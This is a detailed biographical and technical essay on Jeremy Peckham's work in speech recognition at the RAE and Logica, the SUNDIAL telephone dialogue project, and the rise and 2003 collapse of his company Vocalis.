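# Jeremy Peckham: from speech recognition research and business to Christian writing on AI

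## Speech research at the Royal Aircraft Establishment and Logica

Jeremy Peckham is a British technologist who worked for many years on speech recognition, the use of computers to turn spoken words into text or commands, and who now writes about artificial intelligence for Christian readers. He began as a government scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), then moved to the software company Logica, where he directed SUNDIAL, a European project on spoken dialogue by telephone. In 1993 he took the speech business out of Logica in a management buyout, and The Independent soon reported on the new company, Vocalis. He published *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* in 2021 and drew on it in *Made in His image* (2023), an article on what the Bible's account of human beings implies for the use of AI. His author biography on ElevenReader, a service for listening to books,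 places much of his career "in the field of Artificial Intelligence". How much weight that credential gives his opinions on AI depends on the work he did as a speech engineer.

### How a recogniser of around 1980 worked

A recogniser of that period compared sound patterns without using the meaning of the words. It measured, many times a second, how much energy the voice held in each frequency band, so that a spoken word became a short series of spectra. The user trained the machine by saying each word in the vocabulary, and the machine stored the resulting series as that word's template. When the user spoke again, the machine aligned the new series with every template, stretching or squeezing the time axis to allow for slower or faster speech, and added up the differences. It then put out the word whose template differed least.

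A template made from one person's voice fits other voices badly, so most systems on sale were speaker-dependent. *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983), a paper from the American telephone group Bell, defines a speaker-dependent system as one that each user must train before it can recognise that user's speech. A speaker-independent system can recognise people who have never trained it. A speaker-dependent system can work for pilots, since an aircraft has few of them and they can all spend an hour enrolling, but callers to a bank need a speaker-independent one.

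The other big difference was how the user had to talk. An isolated-word recogniser needs a pause around every word to mark where each pattern starts and stops. Connected speech has no such gaps, and the mouth prepares the next sound while making the present one. The machine then has to work out how many words were spoken and where each began and ended, as well as which words they were. By 1990 engineers were turning from templates to the hidden Markov model, a statistical model that scores how likely a stretch of sound is to be a given word or speech sound. They could estimate the model from recordings of many people, so it suited speaker-independent work much better.

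R. A. Chorley of the avionics firm Smiths Industries summarised the state of speech recognition in *Advanced Avionics and the Military Aircraft Man/Machine Interface* (1982), the proceedings of an AGARD (NATO) symposium held in Blackpool that April. He wrote that most available systems were speaker-dependent and could recognise only isolated words or short groups of words, with questionable accuracy under real operating conditions. The delegates broadly agreed that a speaker-independent system that recognised connected speech perfectly in any cockpit would be readily used, but nobody had one.

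### Pitch, strain and voice commands at Farnborough

Peckham has a first-class degree in applied science, according to *Jeremy Peckham*, a biographical note on FOCLOnline, a site for Christian leaders. His earliest known report for the RAE, from May 1979, is about a device for tracking the fundamental frequency of the voice, not for recognising words. The fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal cords open and close, which listeners hear as pitch. The idea was that strain changes a person's pitch, so a device that tracked the pitch of a pilot or an air traffic controller could measure the strain.

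Peckham tested the idea on controllers' radio messages taped in busy and quiet periods during the 1978 Farnborough airshow, and described the recordings in a second report in June 1980. *Voice Stress Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of methods for studying controllers, reproduces the abstracts of both reports and gives figures for the one controller he had analysed by then. The controller's mean pitch rose from 154 to 179 hertz and varied less. Peckham concluded that several 20-second stretches of voiced speech were enough to tell busy periods from quiet ones.

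The difference is clear, but the sample was very small. The catalogue notes that Peckham used the most stressed of the controllers, that he had equipment problems, and that the analyser needed at least 20 seconds of speech, which ruled out the short messages that probably make up much of what controllers say. Noise may also have affected the pitch measurements. Chorley reported from Blackpool that noise in a pilot's headphones makes him shout and raises his pitch, and the busy hours of an airshow may well be the loud ones too. More generally, the catalogue notes that nobody had a system that could separate strain from ambient noise and other influences. The RAE eventually dropped the programme. Staff at EEC, the Eurocontrol air traffic research centre, could not reproduce the promising effects that others had reported, and the catalogue lists the method's status as "Dubious". Peckham's first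 attempt to have a machine infer something about a person from a signal was encouraging at first but came to little.

His other known report of 1980, written with J. Laycock, is titled *Improved piloting performance whilst using direct voice input*. Direct voice input is the aviation term for controlling cockpit equipment by speech recognition. Only the title was available for this section. It shows that he was working on voice commands for pilots by 1980 and that he and Laycock believed they had found an improvement, but not what the pilots had to do or how large the improvement was.

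The difficulties of recognising speech in an aircraft are much better documented, through flight trials that a different group ran at the RAE's Bedford site. Cooke (1990), in *RAE Bedford's Experience of Using Direct Voice Input (DVI) in the Cockpit*, describes how the trials began in late 1981 on a BAC 1-11, a civil airliner used as a flying laboratory. He does not name Peckham, and the trials are not part of Peckham's record, but they show the problem as it stood when Peckham left government research.

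The Bedford team started with an American isolated-word machine, the Threshold T-500, and a vocabulary of 52 words consisting of the phonetic alphabet from alpha to zulu and the numbers one to twenty-six. Each user trained the machine by saying every word ten times. Everyone found this too long, and Cooke saw a risk that bored speakers would give unrepresentative samples, which would make poor templates. The machine got 9% of words wrong in the laboratory and 37% wrong in flight. The sound level in the cockpit was 72 decibels on the ground and reached 85 at 300 knots. Aircrew who had to pause after each digit when reading out radio frequencies found this "slow, unnatural, irritating and distracting".

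Better equipment soon fixed much of this. In early 1982 the team received the Marconi SR 128, which accepted connected words, needed one training sample for each word, and made some allowance for background noise. Its error rate in flight was between 0.6% and 2.1%, depending on the microphone. After the team connected it to the navigation equipment, one route change that had required 37 button pushes took a few spoken phrases and half the time.

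With a vocabulary of 235 words, pilots under load then forgot the phrasing the machine required, even though they had helped to choose it. One asked Cooke over the intercom what he had to say to go direct to Whiskey India Tango, and Cooke suggested "Go Direct Whiskey India Tango". Cooke thought the longer-term solution was a recogniser intelligent enough to interpret what the pilot meant. Chorley had already reported evidence that speaking might load a pilot as heavily as using a keyboard.

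### Logica and LOGOS

Peckham probably moved to Logica between June 1980, the date of his last known RAE report, and 1982, when he, Green, Canning and Stephens published a paper on LOGOS, Logica's real-time speech recogniser. He could have left the RAE a little earlier, since government reports often come out some time after the work. Neither FOCLOnline nor ElevenReader gives a date for the move.

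By 1981 Logica had developed a real-time speech recogniser that used spectral pattern matching, the comparison of incoming spectra with stored ones. *Britain scores in easier man‐machine communication* (1981), a short article in the journal *Sensor Review*, described the system and credited the original work to the Joint Speech Research Unit, a government laboratory. Researchers there had been working on connected words, and in 1982 they published a one-pass method. A program using this method goes through the sound once, extends every possible sequence of templates as it goes, and keeps the best-scoring route to each point. It finds the word boundaries while identifying the words, so the speech doesn't have to be cut into words first.

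The underlying science came from a public laboratory, which affects what Peckham can claim credit for. According to the 1981 description, Logica's contribution was to turn that science into a machine that could keep up with a speaker. This was serious engineering that few firms anywhere could have done in 1981, but it was different from inventing the method. Logica's machine also did not win every customer. Cooke recalled that in late 1981 "no suitable UK device existed" for the Bedford trials, and when the team at Peckham's old employer bought a British device a few months later, it came from Marconi. Cooke gives no reason, but a prototype that ran well in an office may have been unfit for use in flight.

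### A way of testing recognisers

Buyers had no good way to compare speech recognisers. A supplier could truthfully quote 99% accuracy based on ten well-separated words spoken by a cooperative speaker in a quiet room. The Bedford team had to devise their own test before they could start. At Logica, Peckham and J. A. Knight developed Recogniser Sensitivity Analysis to address this problem. Thomas (1987) credits the method to them in *The Prediction of Speech Recogniser Performance by the Use of Laboratory Experiments*. He dates it to 1982 in his text but lists a Logica report of August 1984 for the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, and the later date looks safer.

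The usual laboratory test was to play a large, haphazard collection of recordings to the machine and count the mistakes. This gave a single score that applied to those voices and conditions but was a poor guide to others. Knight and Peckham proposed choosing recordings that covered a controlled range of values for each property of speech that might matter. Thomas lists seven: voice quality (breathy or croaky, for instance), syllable rate, mean pitch, the shape of the vocal tract, speaking intensity, how easily the words could be confused, and how intelligible they were. Peckham had been tracking mean pitch at Farnborough.

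An engineer would first measure how those properties varied where the recogniser was to work, such as in a fast jet or on a telephone line. He would then run existing recordings with matching values through the recogniser and measure how steeply its performance fell as each property changed. He could use those slopes to predict how well the recogniser would work in the field. Thomas compared the approach to computer benchmarks, where a buyer wants to know the disk speed as well as the processor speed.

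To score the results the Logica team used a measure from information theory, relative information loss, which R. Moore had adapted for speech recognition in 1977. It starts from the uncertainty about which word the speaker will say. If the vocabulary contains words v₁ to v_N, and word vᵢ comes up with probability P(vᵢ), that uncertainty in bits is

H(V) = −Σᵢ P(vᵢ) log₂ P(vᵢ)

For ten equally likely digits it comes to 3.32 bits. The next quantity is the uncertainty that remains once the recogniser has given its output uⱼ:

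H(V|U) = −Σⱼ P(uⱼ) Σᵢ P(vᵢ|uⱼ) log₂ P(vᵢ|uⱼ)

The relative information loss is the second divided by the first. A perfect recogniser leaves no uncertainty and scores 0, and one that guesses blindly scores 1. (Thomas states the scale the other way round, with 1 for perfection, which does not fit his own formula.)

This is more useful than a plain error count because it distinguishes between machines with the same error rate. A machine that recognises eight digits perfectly but picks at random between "five" and "nine" gets 10% of digits wrong. A second machine that also gets 10% wrong, but with its errors spread evenly over all the digits, loses about 24% of the information, compared with about 6% for the first. The first machine is also far easier to repair, since the designer can change one of the confused words. Cooke recommended this as a last resort for pairs such as "fix" and "six",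 where "plot" could replace "fix".

The work was part of the Alvey programme, the British government's scheme for joint research in information technology, and received money from the Department of Trade and Industry. Logica's partners were the National Physical Laboratory, Smiths Industries, University College London and the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. By the end of the decade the team was running experiments. In *The sensitivity of speech recognisers to speaker variability and speaker variation*, Thomas, Peckham and colleagues (1989) asked whether simple mathematical terms could describe the differences between speakers, and whether those differences were related to a recogniser's performance. In *A determination of the sensitivity of speech recognisers to speaker variability*, Thomas, Peckham and Frangoulis (1989) presented work on the same subject at an IEEE conference in Glasgow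 that year.

Winski and Kordi (1991) provided the best support for the idea. In *Assessment of continuous speech recognisers using recogniser sensitivity analysis*, they applied the method to a speaker-independent recogniser of connected words. Three properties (relative energy, word duration and the speaker's consistency) accounted for over 86% of the variation in its performance. The three did not interact significantly, so an engineer could predict the effect of each one separately. Knight and Peckham's idea depended on this, although Winski and Kordi showed it for only a single set of data.

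Chorley had reported a standing objection to tests that use recordings in 1982. A pilot using a real system soon adapts his speech to suit it, but a recorded voice cannot adapt, so the results are likely to mislead. Thomas partly agreed. He thought field trials were probably more accurate, though expensive and awkward to run, and expected that for many applications laboratory tests would guide the choice of a recogniser without replacing the trial. The method holds up well for that more limited purpose, but it did little for customers in general. In 1992 Jones, Frankish and Hapeshi still complained in *Automatic speech recognition in practice* that prospective users had little independent guidance on whether a proposed system would succeed.

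### From recognition to enquiry

Peckham's other British project of the 1980s, VODIS (voice operated database inquiry system), was closer to what he did next. Its users would query a database by speaking. There is little published evidence of his part in it. *Speech Understanding and Dialogue over the telephone*, his 1991 overview of SUNDIAL, names VODIS as one of the national projects whose experience the European partners were building on, and cites a 1989 paper of his own alongside those of other groups. He wrote that several of the earlier projects had already demonstrated speech understanding with vocabularies of around 1,000 words, but did not specify which, so the figure cannot be attributed to VODIS.

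All of those demonstrations were speaker-dependent, but a telephone enquiry service would have to recognise natural speech from strangers over poor lines. In a test reported in the same overview, the researchers used the Alvey method on telephone-quality speech and correctly recognised 95.6% of words from speakers who had not trained the machine. However, the vocabulary was only 31 words, spoken one at a time.

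## The SUNDIAL project: holding a conversation with a computer by telephone

SUNDIAL, short for Speech Understanding and Dialogue, aimed to build a telephone system that could understand callers who asked in their own words when a plane would land. A 31-word recogniser could run a simple telephone menu, but it could not handle such questions. The project ran from September 1988 to August 1993 and was partly funded by ESPRIT, the European Community's programme for joint research in information technology. It planned systems in English, French, German and Italian that would recognise 1,000 to 2,000 words from any caller on an ordinary telephone.

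### The partners, the budget and the director

Logica led the project and worked on the English system with the University of Surrey. The French partners were Cap Gemini Innovation, the University of Rennes and the telecommunications laboratory CNET. The Italian partners were CSELT, Saritel and the Turin Polytechnic, and the German partners were Siemens, Daimler-Benz and the University of Erlangen. Infovox, a Swedish firm, worked on speech synthesis as Logica's subcontractor. The English and French systems were to handle flight enquiries and reservations, and the German and Italian systems were to handle train timetables.

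SUNDIAL took about 170 person-years of work. It was the largest speech and language project in Europe at the time, according to Fraser (1993), in *The SUNDIAL Speech Understanding and Dialogue Project*. Fraser had worked on SUNDIAL himself, and by 1993 he was at Peckham's new company, Vocalis.

The two published budget figures differ. At the launch, the trade news service Tech Monitor reported that SUNDIAL stood to receive around £22m from ESPRIT, while Peckham's biography on ElevenReader calls it a 20m euro project. The euro did not exist in 1988, so the second figure must originally have been in ECU, the Community's unit of account, which later converted to euros one for one. In 1988 an ECU was worth about two-thirds of a pound, so 20m ECU was roughly £13m, or £78,000 for each person-year. Tech Monitor's figure works out at £129,000 for each person-year, and would cover only the Community's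 share. The simplest explanation is that somebody wrote pounds instead of ECU, in which case the two figures nearly match. This remains a guess, because the Community's project database, CORDIS, lists no cost.

Tech Monitor lists Peckham as speech and language manager at Logica Cambridge, while his biography gives his title as "Project Director". He could have held both posts, since Logica was the project's prime contractor and co-ordinator. The project's papers suggest what the job involved. A dozen organisations had to agree on one architecture, with fixed interfaces between its parts, so that they could exchange software and compare results. Someone had to divide the experiments among them, keep them to deadlines for working prototypes, and explain the project to outsiders, as Peckham did for American researchers in 1991. Other people wrote the more detailed papers on the recognisers and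 the dialogue software. SUNDIAL is therefore good evidence that Peckham could run a large research project and understood its parts, but weak evidence that he invented any of them.

### One flight enquiry, from sound to reply

Peckham included a sample call in his 1991 overview to illustrate what the partners were aiming for. In it, the caller hesitates several times while asking exactly when flight AJ296 from Chicago will arrive in London that day.

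Speech contains frequencies up to about 10,000 hertz, but a telephone line carries only those from 400 to 3,400, which removes some of the sound that distinguishes one consonant from another. The system's front end turns the remaining sound into a series of spectra and scores them with hidden Markov models.

A hidden Markov model of a speech sound has a few states in a row, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. At each time step the model either stays in its present state or moves on, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different spectra. The states are "hidden" because the computer receives only the spectra and has to infer the states behind them. For spectra o₁ to o_T and a path through states s₁ to s_T, the probability is

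P(o, s) = Πₜ a(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) · b(sₜ, oₜ)

Here a is the probability of moving from one state to the next or staying in the same one, and b is the probability that the state produces the observed spectrum. The recogniser looks for the path through the states with the highest product of these probabilities. Staying longer in a state allows for slow speech, much as stretching a template did, and the spread of b allows for different voices.

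SUNDIAL used models of speech sounds, usually with separate versions for different neighbouring sounds. Each word was represented by a string of these models, so engineers could add a city's name to the vocabulary by writing down its pronunciation. They modelled digits and small grammatical words separately because this improved accuracy. These techniques predated SUNDIAL. Moore records in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* that Kai-Fu Lee demonstrated SPHINX, a speaker-independent recogniser of continuous speech built on such models, at Carnegie Mellon University in June 1988. Peckham reported that SUNDIAL's recognition of English speech sounds was about as accurate as Lee's.

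The front end outputs a graph of possible words rather than a single sentence, and gives each word a start, an end and a score. In Peckham's example, "want" covers time steps 4 to 8 with a score of −768, and "to" covers steps 9 to 11 with −405. The graph keeps both "flight" and "flights" as alternatives. The scores look like logarithms of probabilities. If they are, the next program can add them along any path through the graph, which gives −1,173 for "want to".

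That program, the parser, looked for a high-scoring route that also made grammatical sense. One version started from the words with the best acoustic scores and worked outwards, so it did not depend on the start of the sentence being clear. It took a few seconds to parse a moderately complex sentence. The parser then wrote the meaning in SIL, a notation that all four language systems shared. For the Chicago call, this would be a request for a flight's arrival time, with its number, origin, destination and date.

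*Dialogue Management for Telephone Information Systems* (McGlashan, Fraser and colleagues, 1992) describes the five modules of the dialogue manager, which handled the next stage. A linguistic interface received the parser's output. A belief module worked out what the words referred to, so that "it" in "it departs from Chicago" became flight AJ296. A dialogue module kept track of who had asked what, and a task module checked whether there was enough information to search the flight database. If there was, a message-planning module chose what to tell the caller. If the search found no flight that morning, the task module could suggest one in the afternoon.

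Finally, a generator turned the plan into words, added marks for intonation, and passed the result to a speech synthesiser. In the example, the system replies that the flight is running early and will arrive at ten fifteen. The caller mishears the time and asks whether "one fifteen" is AM or PM. The system answers "ten fifteen AM", which also corrects the hour.

Because everything between the parser and the generator was in SIL, the partners could connect the English input to the German output, making a system that understood English and spoke German. Fraser wrote that this was so easy that they sometimes did it by mistake.

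### Predictions and repairs

The dialogue manager could also help the recogniser by predicting what the caller would say. If the system has just asked where a flight leaves from, the caller will probably name a place, say that he doesn't know, or ask for the question again. The dialogue module was to send a list of such likely moves to the linguistic interface, which would turn them into patterns of words for the parser to prefer. The parser might then narrow the vocabulary the recogniser had to consider. In early 1991 Peckham was still planning experiments on this, but by 1993 Fraser described predictions from the dialogue as part of the system.

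Predictions cannot prevent every error. In an example from McGlashan and colleagues, a caller wants to fly to Lannion, the Breton town where CNET had its laboratory, but the system hears "London". Both are places, so the prediction does not rule out the mistake. The system therefore stated what it had understood so that the caller could correct it. It could do this in a separate question ("Was that from Berlin?") or as part of the next one ("From Berlin. What time of day does it leave?"). The second way is quicker, but the caller has to interrupt the enquiry to correct a mistake.

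Fraser printed a real call from a newcomer on a long-distance line, and it shows both the method's strength and how tiresome it could be. The caller asked for the arrival time of "today's Madrid flight". The system asked for the flight number, which he didn't know, and then where the flight left from, although he had just mentioned Madrid. He said it again. The system suggested Paris, then Copenhagen, then Madrid, telling him to answer yes or no. It then asked about the destination and departure time, and gave the right answer. The caller spoke fourteen times, twice to correct the system and four times to confirm what it had understood.

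### A person in place of the computer

To learn how people would speak to such a machine before they had one, the designers used "Wizard of Oz" trials, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer. The team began with recordings of calls to British Airways' flight information line and gave volunteers similar enquiries to make. The "wizard" used the airline agent's actual words where possible and spoke through a device that made his voice sound synthetic.

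In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, Fraser and Gilbert (1991) compared 100 of the real calls with 100 simulated ones. Nobody had told the volunteers what was answering, but they concluded that it was a computer and changed how they spoke. They used fewer words, a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, and almost never talked over the other party. Engineers therefore did not have to handle everything people say to each other, and Fraser and Gilbert suggested that designers should keep the voice noticeably artificial. However, the airline's callers were meeting real flights while the volunteers were carrying out set tasks, so the voice may not explain the whole difference.

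A wizard also understands callers better than the real system would. In some trials a menu-driven tool limited the wizard's replies, and later trials combined him with working parts of the real system. Even so, *Design by simulation*, a section of the 1997 EAGLES handbook that draws on SUNDIAL, says it is almost impossible for a person to deliberately mishear a steady 5% of words. The trials were therefore a better guide to what callers were likely to say than to how they would cope with the machine's mistakes.

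### What the percentages measure

Peckham's 1991 overview gives early results for the Italian recogniser, which had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and was tested on telephone-quality sentences from speakers who had not trained it. The partners compared two kinds of hidden Markov model. A discrete model replaces each incoming spectrum with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which loses some detail. A continuous model scores the measurements themselves against smooth probability curves. Word accuracy was 67.13% for the discrete model and 75.83% for the continuous one, so the continuous model made about a quarter fewer errors. CORDIS gives slightly higher figures, 68.5% and 77.6%, for a version with 275 phonetic units instead of 305.

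Word accuracy is stricter than the share of words the machine gets right, because it also penalises words that the speaker never said:

accuracy = (N − S − D − I) / N

N is the number of words spoken, and S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words. If we treat 75.83% as the chance of getting each word right and assume that errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-word sentence wholly right is 0.7583¹⁰, or about 6%. In practice errors tend to cluster, so more sentences would be wholly right, but a system that needed perfect sentences would still have been useless.

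The recogniser could miss most of the words in a polite question about an arrival time without harm, and the caller can repeat the ones that matter. On the same assumptions, a city name has a 76% chance of being recognised the first time and a 98.6% chance of being recognised at least once in three attempts. The Madrid call suggests that the second figure is too hopeful, since a recogniser that gets a name wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. But the gain from repetition explains why the partners put so much work into dialogue, while the American research programme of the time concentrated on better recognition.

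The final trials counted completed enquiries instead of words. A transaction succeeded if the system gave a correct answer, offered a suitable alternative, or rightly found that no answer existed. In Peckham (1993), in *A new generation of spoken dialogue systems*, the headline figure is 96% for English flight enquiries, made by "untrained speakers" over a local exchange, with lower results for members of the public on long-distance lines. Fraser's paper fills in who was calling:

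| System | Callers | Line | Transactions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Vocalis staff who had not helped to build it | Office exchange | 96% |
| English | Newcomers in Guildford, calling Cambridge | Public network | 70% |
| Italian | Newcomers | Office exchange | More than 75% |
| Italian | Members of the project team | Office exchange | More than 95% |

The 96% should be treated with caution because the speakers were untrained only in the sense that they hadn't helped design the system. They worked for a speech company, and most had used a recogniser before. Fraser added that the English trials were small and that these were the best results so far, though broadly in line with a larger set from similar trials. The 70% is the more useful figure for a public service.

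Both the callers and the type of telephone line changed between the two English trials, so the results cannot show which lowered the success rate more. The Italian trials used only office lines, and newcomers still scored about twenty points lower than the team, so inexperience may account for much of the English drop. The French system did less well. *A French oral dialogue system for flight reservations over the telephone* (Magadur, Gavignet and colleagues, 1993) reported 60% success with "semi-naive" users. According to Fraser, failed calls were transferred to a human agent and did not end with wrong information. A service that transferred three in ten callers could still have saved staff a good deal of work.

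Recognition had also improved. *A spoken dialogue system for German intercity train timetable inquiries* (Eckert, Kuhn and colleagues, 1993) reported word accuracy of over 92% for the German system. At 92%, a ten-word sentence would be recognised without error about 43% of the time. However, callers in 1992 waited around ten seconds on average for a reply, though the team expected to get close to real time within six months. Each language had a vocabulary of only about 300 words.

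Peckham wrote in 1993 that the project had taught its members major lessons about designing telephone systems. The clearest lesson in Fraser's paper concerns the dialogue manager. The partners had built a single one to handle every language and task, but it was sometimes difficult to work with because it was so flexible and had so many authors in four countries. Each language group ended up making its own variant, and in Italy the local variant performed better than the shared one with both newcomers and experts. The common architecture that Peckham's project had set out to build therefore partly failed, although the variants kept its main ideas.

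Peckham's biography claims that SUNDIAL "broke new ground in AI". The claim is fair for conversation by telephone, as SUNDIAL was among the first projects to report results for natural speech over the public network. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies* later adopted three of the project's measures of dialogue, including transaction success.

### Speech systems in 2026

Most practical systems still chain separate programs together, now usually a speech recogniser, a large language model and a speech synthesiser, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). The language model does the work of SUNDIAL's parser, dialogue manager and message generator. It learns this from enormous amounts of text, whereas SUNDIAL's researchers wrote grammars and dialogue rules by hand for each narrow task. Some newer models drop the chain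 and work on sound directly. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, released to developers in September 2026 with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder reasoning to other models. Telephone tasks remain difficult. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial voice models on telephone-quality audio. The best completed 49% of the tasks, though these included insurance and banking problems far harder than finding out when a flight from Madrid lands.

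## Vocalis from the 1993 buyout to its collapse in 2003

Peckham left Logica in 1993 through a management buyout, in which the managers of its Voice Systems Division bought the division from the company. It became Vocalis, a Cambridge company. According to Tech Monitor, Vocalis began by writing customised speech recognition software to automate telephone directory networks. From about the beginning of 1995 it also developed two standard products, Operetta and Speechtel, which it could sell to many customers without building a new system for each.

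### One call through Operetta

Operetta was an automatic switchboard for small organisations and branch offices with up to 100 extensions. Someone in the office first had to set it up with the names of the staff. *Call routing by name recognition* (1996), an IEEE workshop paper on Operetta's field trial, reports that the setup took no specialist knowledge of speech technology.

Operetta answered calls and asked callers for their name and the name of the person they wanted. It probably had to recognise only the second name, by picking the best match from its list, since a recording of the first was enough to announce the caller. According to Tech Monitor, the system then replayed the information to a receptionist, who diverted the call to the right line.

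The receptionist's share of the work is uncertain. A year later Tech Monitor described Operetta as automating the dialogue a caller would normally have with an operator, and the field-trial paper claims "high levels of automation". The receptionist may have dealt only with calls that the machine could not place. Unlike a receptionist, Operetta could also take eight calls at once, and it did so on cheap equipment.

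The automatic switchboards already on sale made callers adapt to the machine, whereas Operetta let them answer much as they would answer a person. *Call routing by name recognition* reports that the majority of callers in the field behaved in a way the system could manage. That is encouraging, but a majority could still mean that three calls in ten were mishandled, and an office with that failure rate would probably soon go back to a receptionist.

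The task was much easier than SUNDIAL's flight enquiries. Operetta only had to identify one fact from a short list, and a receptionist could correct a mistake in seconds. A modest recogniser that would have handled conversation poorly could therefore still work well enough for a useful switchboard.

Peckham's *Vocalis Exploring the limits of spoken dialogue systems* (1997) was a paper for an Institution of Electrical Engineers colloquium on voice technology for telecommunications. Its title suggests that he was still interested in the harder problem of how far a machine could carry a conversation, although his company sold products that needed hardly any dialogue.

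### Speechtel and telephone banking

Speechtel (sometimes spelled SpeechTell) let fixed and mobile telephone companies offer their subscribers voice-controlled services. It ran on an "intelligent network", in which computers attached to the telephone exchanges provide services beyond connecting calls. A small Cambridge firm could not easily sell such equipment to telephone companies abroad, so Vocalis made an agreement for the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson to market Vocalis's applications worldwide.

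This was probably Vocalis's most important early deal, but it was not exclusive. Tech Monitor reported that Ericsson had also signed up a rival speech company and would use both as suppliers. Vocalis therefore had to compete for orders even within its main partnership.

Telephone banking was the other strong market. The Vocalis system for the Chelsea Building Society let customers transfer money and hear their balance and recent transactions. These tasks suit a machine, as Operetta's did, because the caller chooses from a few actions and mostly supplies numbers.

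By early 2002 the system at Abbey National, then a large British bank, was handling over 1.5 million calls a month, or about 50,000 a day, according to Finextra's *Vocalis bags two financial services call centre contracts*. The figure does not show how many customers spoke their requests and how many pressed keys, but it is good evidence that Vocalis could build a system that a bank was willing to depend on.

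### The flotation and the first accounts

In July 1996 Vocalis floated on the London Stock Exchange. It planned to raise about £5m by placing shares with selected investors, at a price that valued the company at £25m. The money was for marketing the new products and for working capital. Tech Monitor later reported that the flotation raised $7.3m, which is £4.4m at the rate of $1.665 to the pound that it used for the company's results. Listing costs or a change in the exchange rate could explain the difference.

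The flotation valued Vocalis at nearly fifty times its annual sales. Tech Monitor reported revenue of $3.3m for the year to March 1997, up 275%, which implies only about £0.5m in the year before the flotation. Investors must have expected the market for speech recognition to grow much larger.

In that first year as a public company, Vocalis lost about £1.9m (a later report in pounds gives £1.8m) on revenue of about £2.0m. It had lost about £1.2m the year before. At the new rate of loss, the money from the flotation would have lasted a little over two years.

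This is not unusual for a young technology company, and sales had almost quadrupled. But it left Vocalis vulnerable if an order came late. Telephone companies and banks buy large systems, take a long time to decide, and can postpone a purchase with little harm. Vocalis had 66 staff by late 1997 and had to pay them whether or not the order came.

### Peckham's position and the change of chief executive

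Peckham founded the company and, according to his own biography, launched its public offering. His exact position is less clear. Tech Monitor's reports on the flotation and the 1997 results do not mention him and name only one officer, the chairman, Roy Cotterill. Peckham was probably still with the company in the summer of 1997, because the catalogue entry for his paper at a colloquium that year lists his employer as Vocalis Group plc. The entry places the company in California, presumably by misreading Cambridge, and records the date of the colloquium as 35593, which as a spreadsheet date is 12 June 1997.

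Charles Halle arrived as the new chief executive early the next year. The company's statement in Tech Monitor's *Vocalis Group Board Change* (2001) says he joined the board in January 1998, while The Wall Street Transcript's *Charles Halle* (1999) says he joined Vocalis in February. He came from IBM, where he had been a director in the unit that sold network and internet services and had earlier run the business in northern Europe and South Africa. His job at Vocalis was to make money from the technology, and his background was in selling computers and services rather than speech research.

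When Vocalis announced its results for the year to March 1998, Tech Monitor wrote that the previous year's loss had been a factor in "the former chief executive officer's decision to pursue other interests". It did not name the executive, so the remark does not establish that Peckham held the post or left because of the losses. The date and terms of his departure remain unknown.

Peckham may have run Vocalis earlier, but Halle was in charge by February 1998. Peckham could have stayed on as a director, an adviser or a shareholder, but Halle and his successor made most of the decisions over the next five years.

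### A small profit and a warning

Vocalis reported its best results yet for the year to March 1998. Revenue rose from £2m to £6.2m, mostly from Speechtel, and the company made a profit of £32,000 after a loss the year before. Halle had been in the job for only about the last two months of that year, so most of the credit for those sales belongs to whoever was in charge before him.

The profit was about 0.5% of sales, so one delayed contract could wipe it out. Tech Monitor expected considerable growth but doubted that a company of this size could survive on its own against fierce competition.

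Within months, Vocalis warned that customers had postponed several high-value orders and that it might make a loss after all, and its shares fell 50% in a day. Tech Monitor reported that the company blamed the telecommunications market, especially in the Far East. Vocalis had £2.8m in cash at the end of the financial year, but its reliance on a few big orders made its future unpredictable. It lost £1.1m in the year to March 1999.

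### Talking e-mail

Under Halle, Vocalis then turned to the internet, which it had identified in 1997 as a likely source of money. Its new product, SpeechMail, let people use their e-mail from any telephone. A speech synthesiser read messages aloud, and users gave voice commands to move through them or send a reply. Another product, SpeecHTML, gave access to the internet by telephone, and the American telecommunications company MCI WorldCom was among those trying it.

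In August 1999 Vocalis signed an agreement with Freeserve, Britain's leading internet service provider. The Independent's *Freeserve logs on to talking e-mail* reported that Freeserve would offer SpeechMail free to its more than a million customers, and that the companies would share the revenue from the phone calls. Vocalis had recently raised £8.7m from its shareholders, and its shares rose 13.5p to 110p on the day. In October 2000 Vocalis made a similar deal in the United States with an association of some 200 internet providers, which could then offer SpeechMail to their own customers, according to The Register's *Vocalis talks the walk* (2000).

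These agreements gave Vocalis access to a very large number of people, but under the Freeserve deal it earned money only when customers rang up to hear their e-mail. The arrangement meant that Vocalis no longer depended on a few large orders, but it now needed people to use the service regularly, which the public was not yet in the habit of doing.

In the Microsoft blog post *Disappointing news*, a former employee of Entropic, a rival speech company in Cambridge, recalls that Vocalis had good partnerships and looked as if it would do really well. They blame its later failure on the dotcom crash.

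### The collapse

Halle resigned in June 2001. Paul Wright, the finance director, took on the duties of chief operating officer and later became chief executive. In December 2001 Vocalis raised another £4.1m by selling new shares. Early in 2002 it announced contracts worth over £2m in total with Abbey National, the Chelsea Building Society and the energy supplier Powergen. Wright expected to start the new financial year with a strong list of likely orders.

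Vocalis received too few orders. It lost £1.5m in the six months to September 2002, and in March 2003 it lowered its revenue forecast because sales were taking longer than planned to close. By the end of June it had £1.1m in cash, enough for about three months at the £375,000 a month it was spending. In July it admitted that it was receiving no orders, and gave its small size as one of the reasons. Its lack of money was probably making the problem worse, since a bank or an energy company has good reason not to buy a telephone system from a supplier that may be about to close.

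On 20 August 2003 the company went into administration, the British procedure in which an insolvency specialist takes control of a failing company. As Cope (2003) reported in *Vocalis goes under with £1.5m debts*, the IT company netdecisions bought the main business for £1 and took on part of the debts. The administrators hoped to save nearly all of the 60 jobs and expected to repay creditors in full, with little left for shareholders. Wright left with a pay-off of around £100,000.

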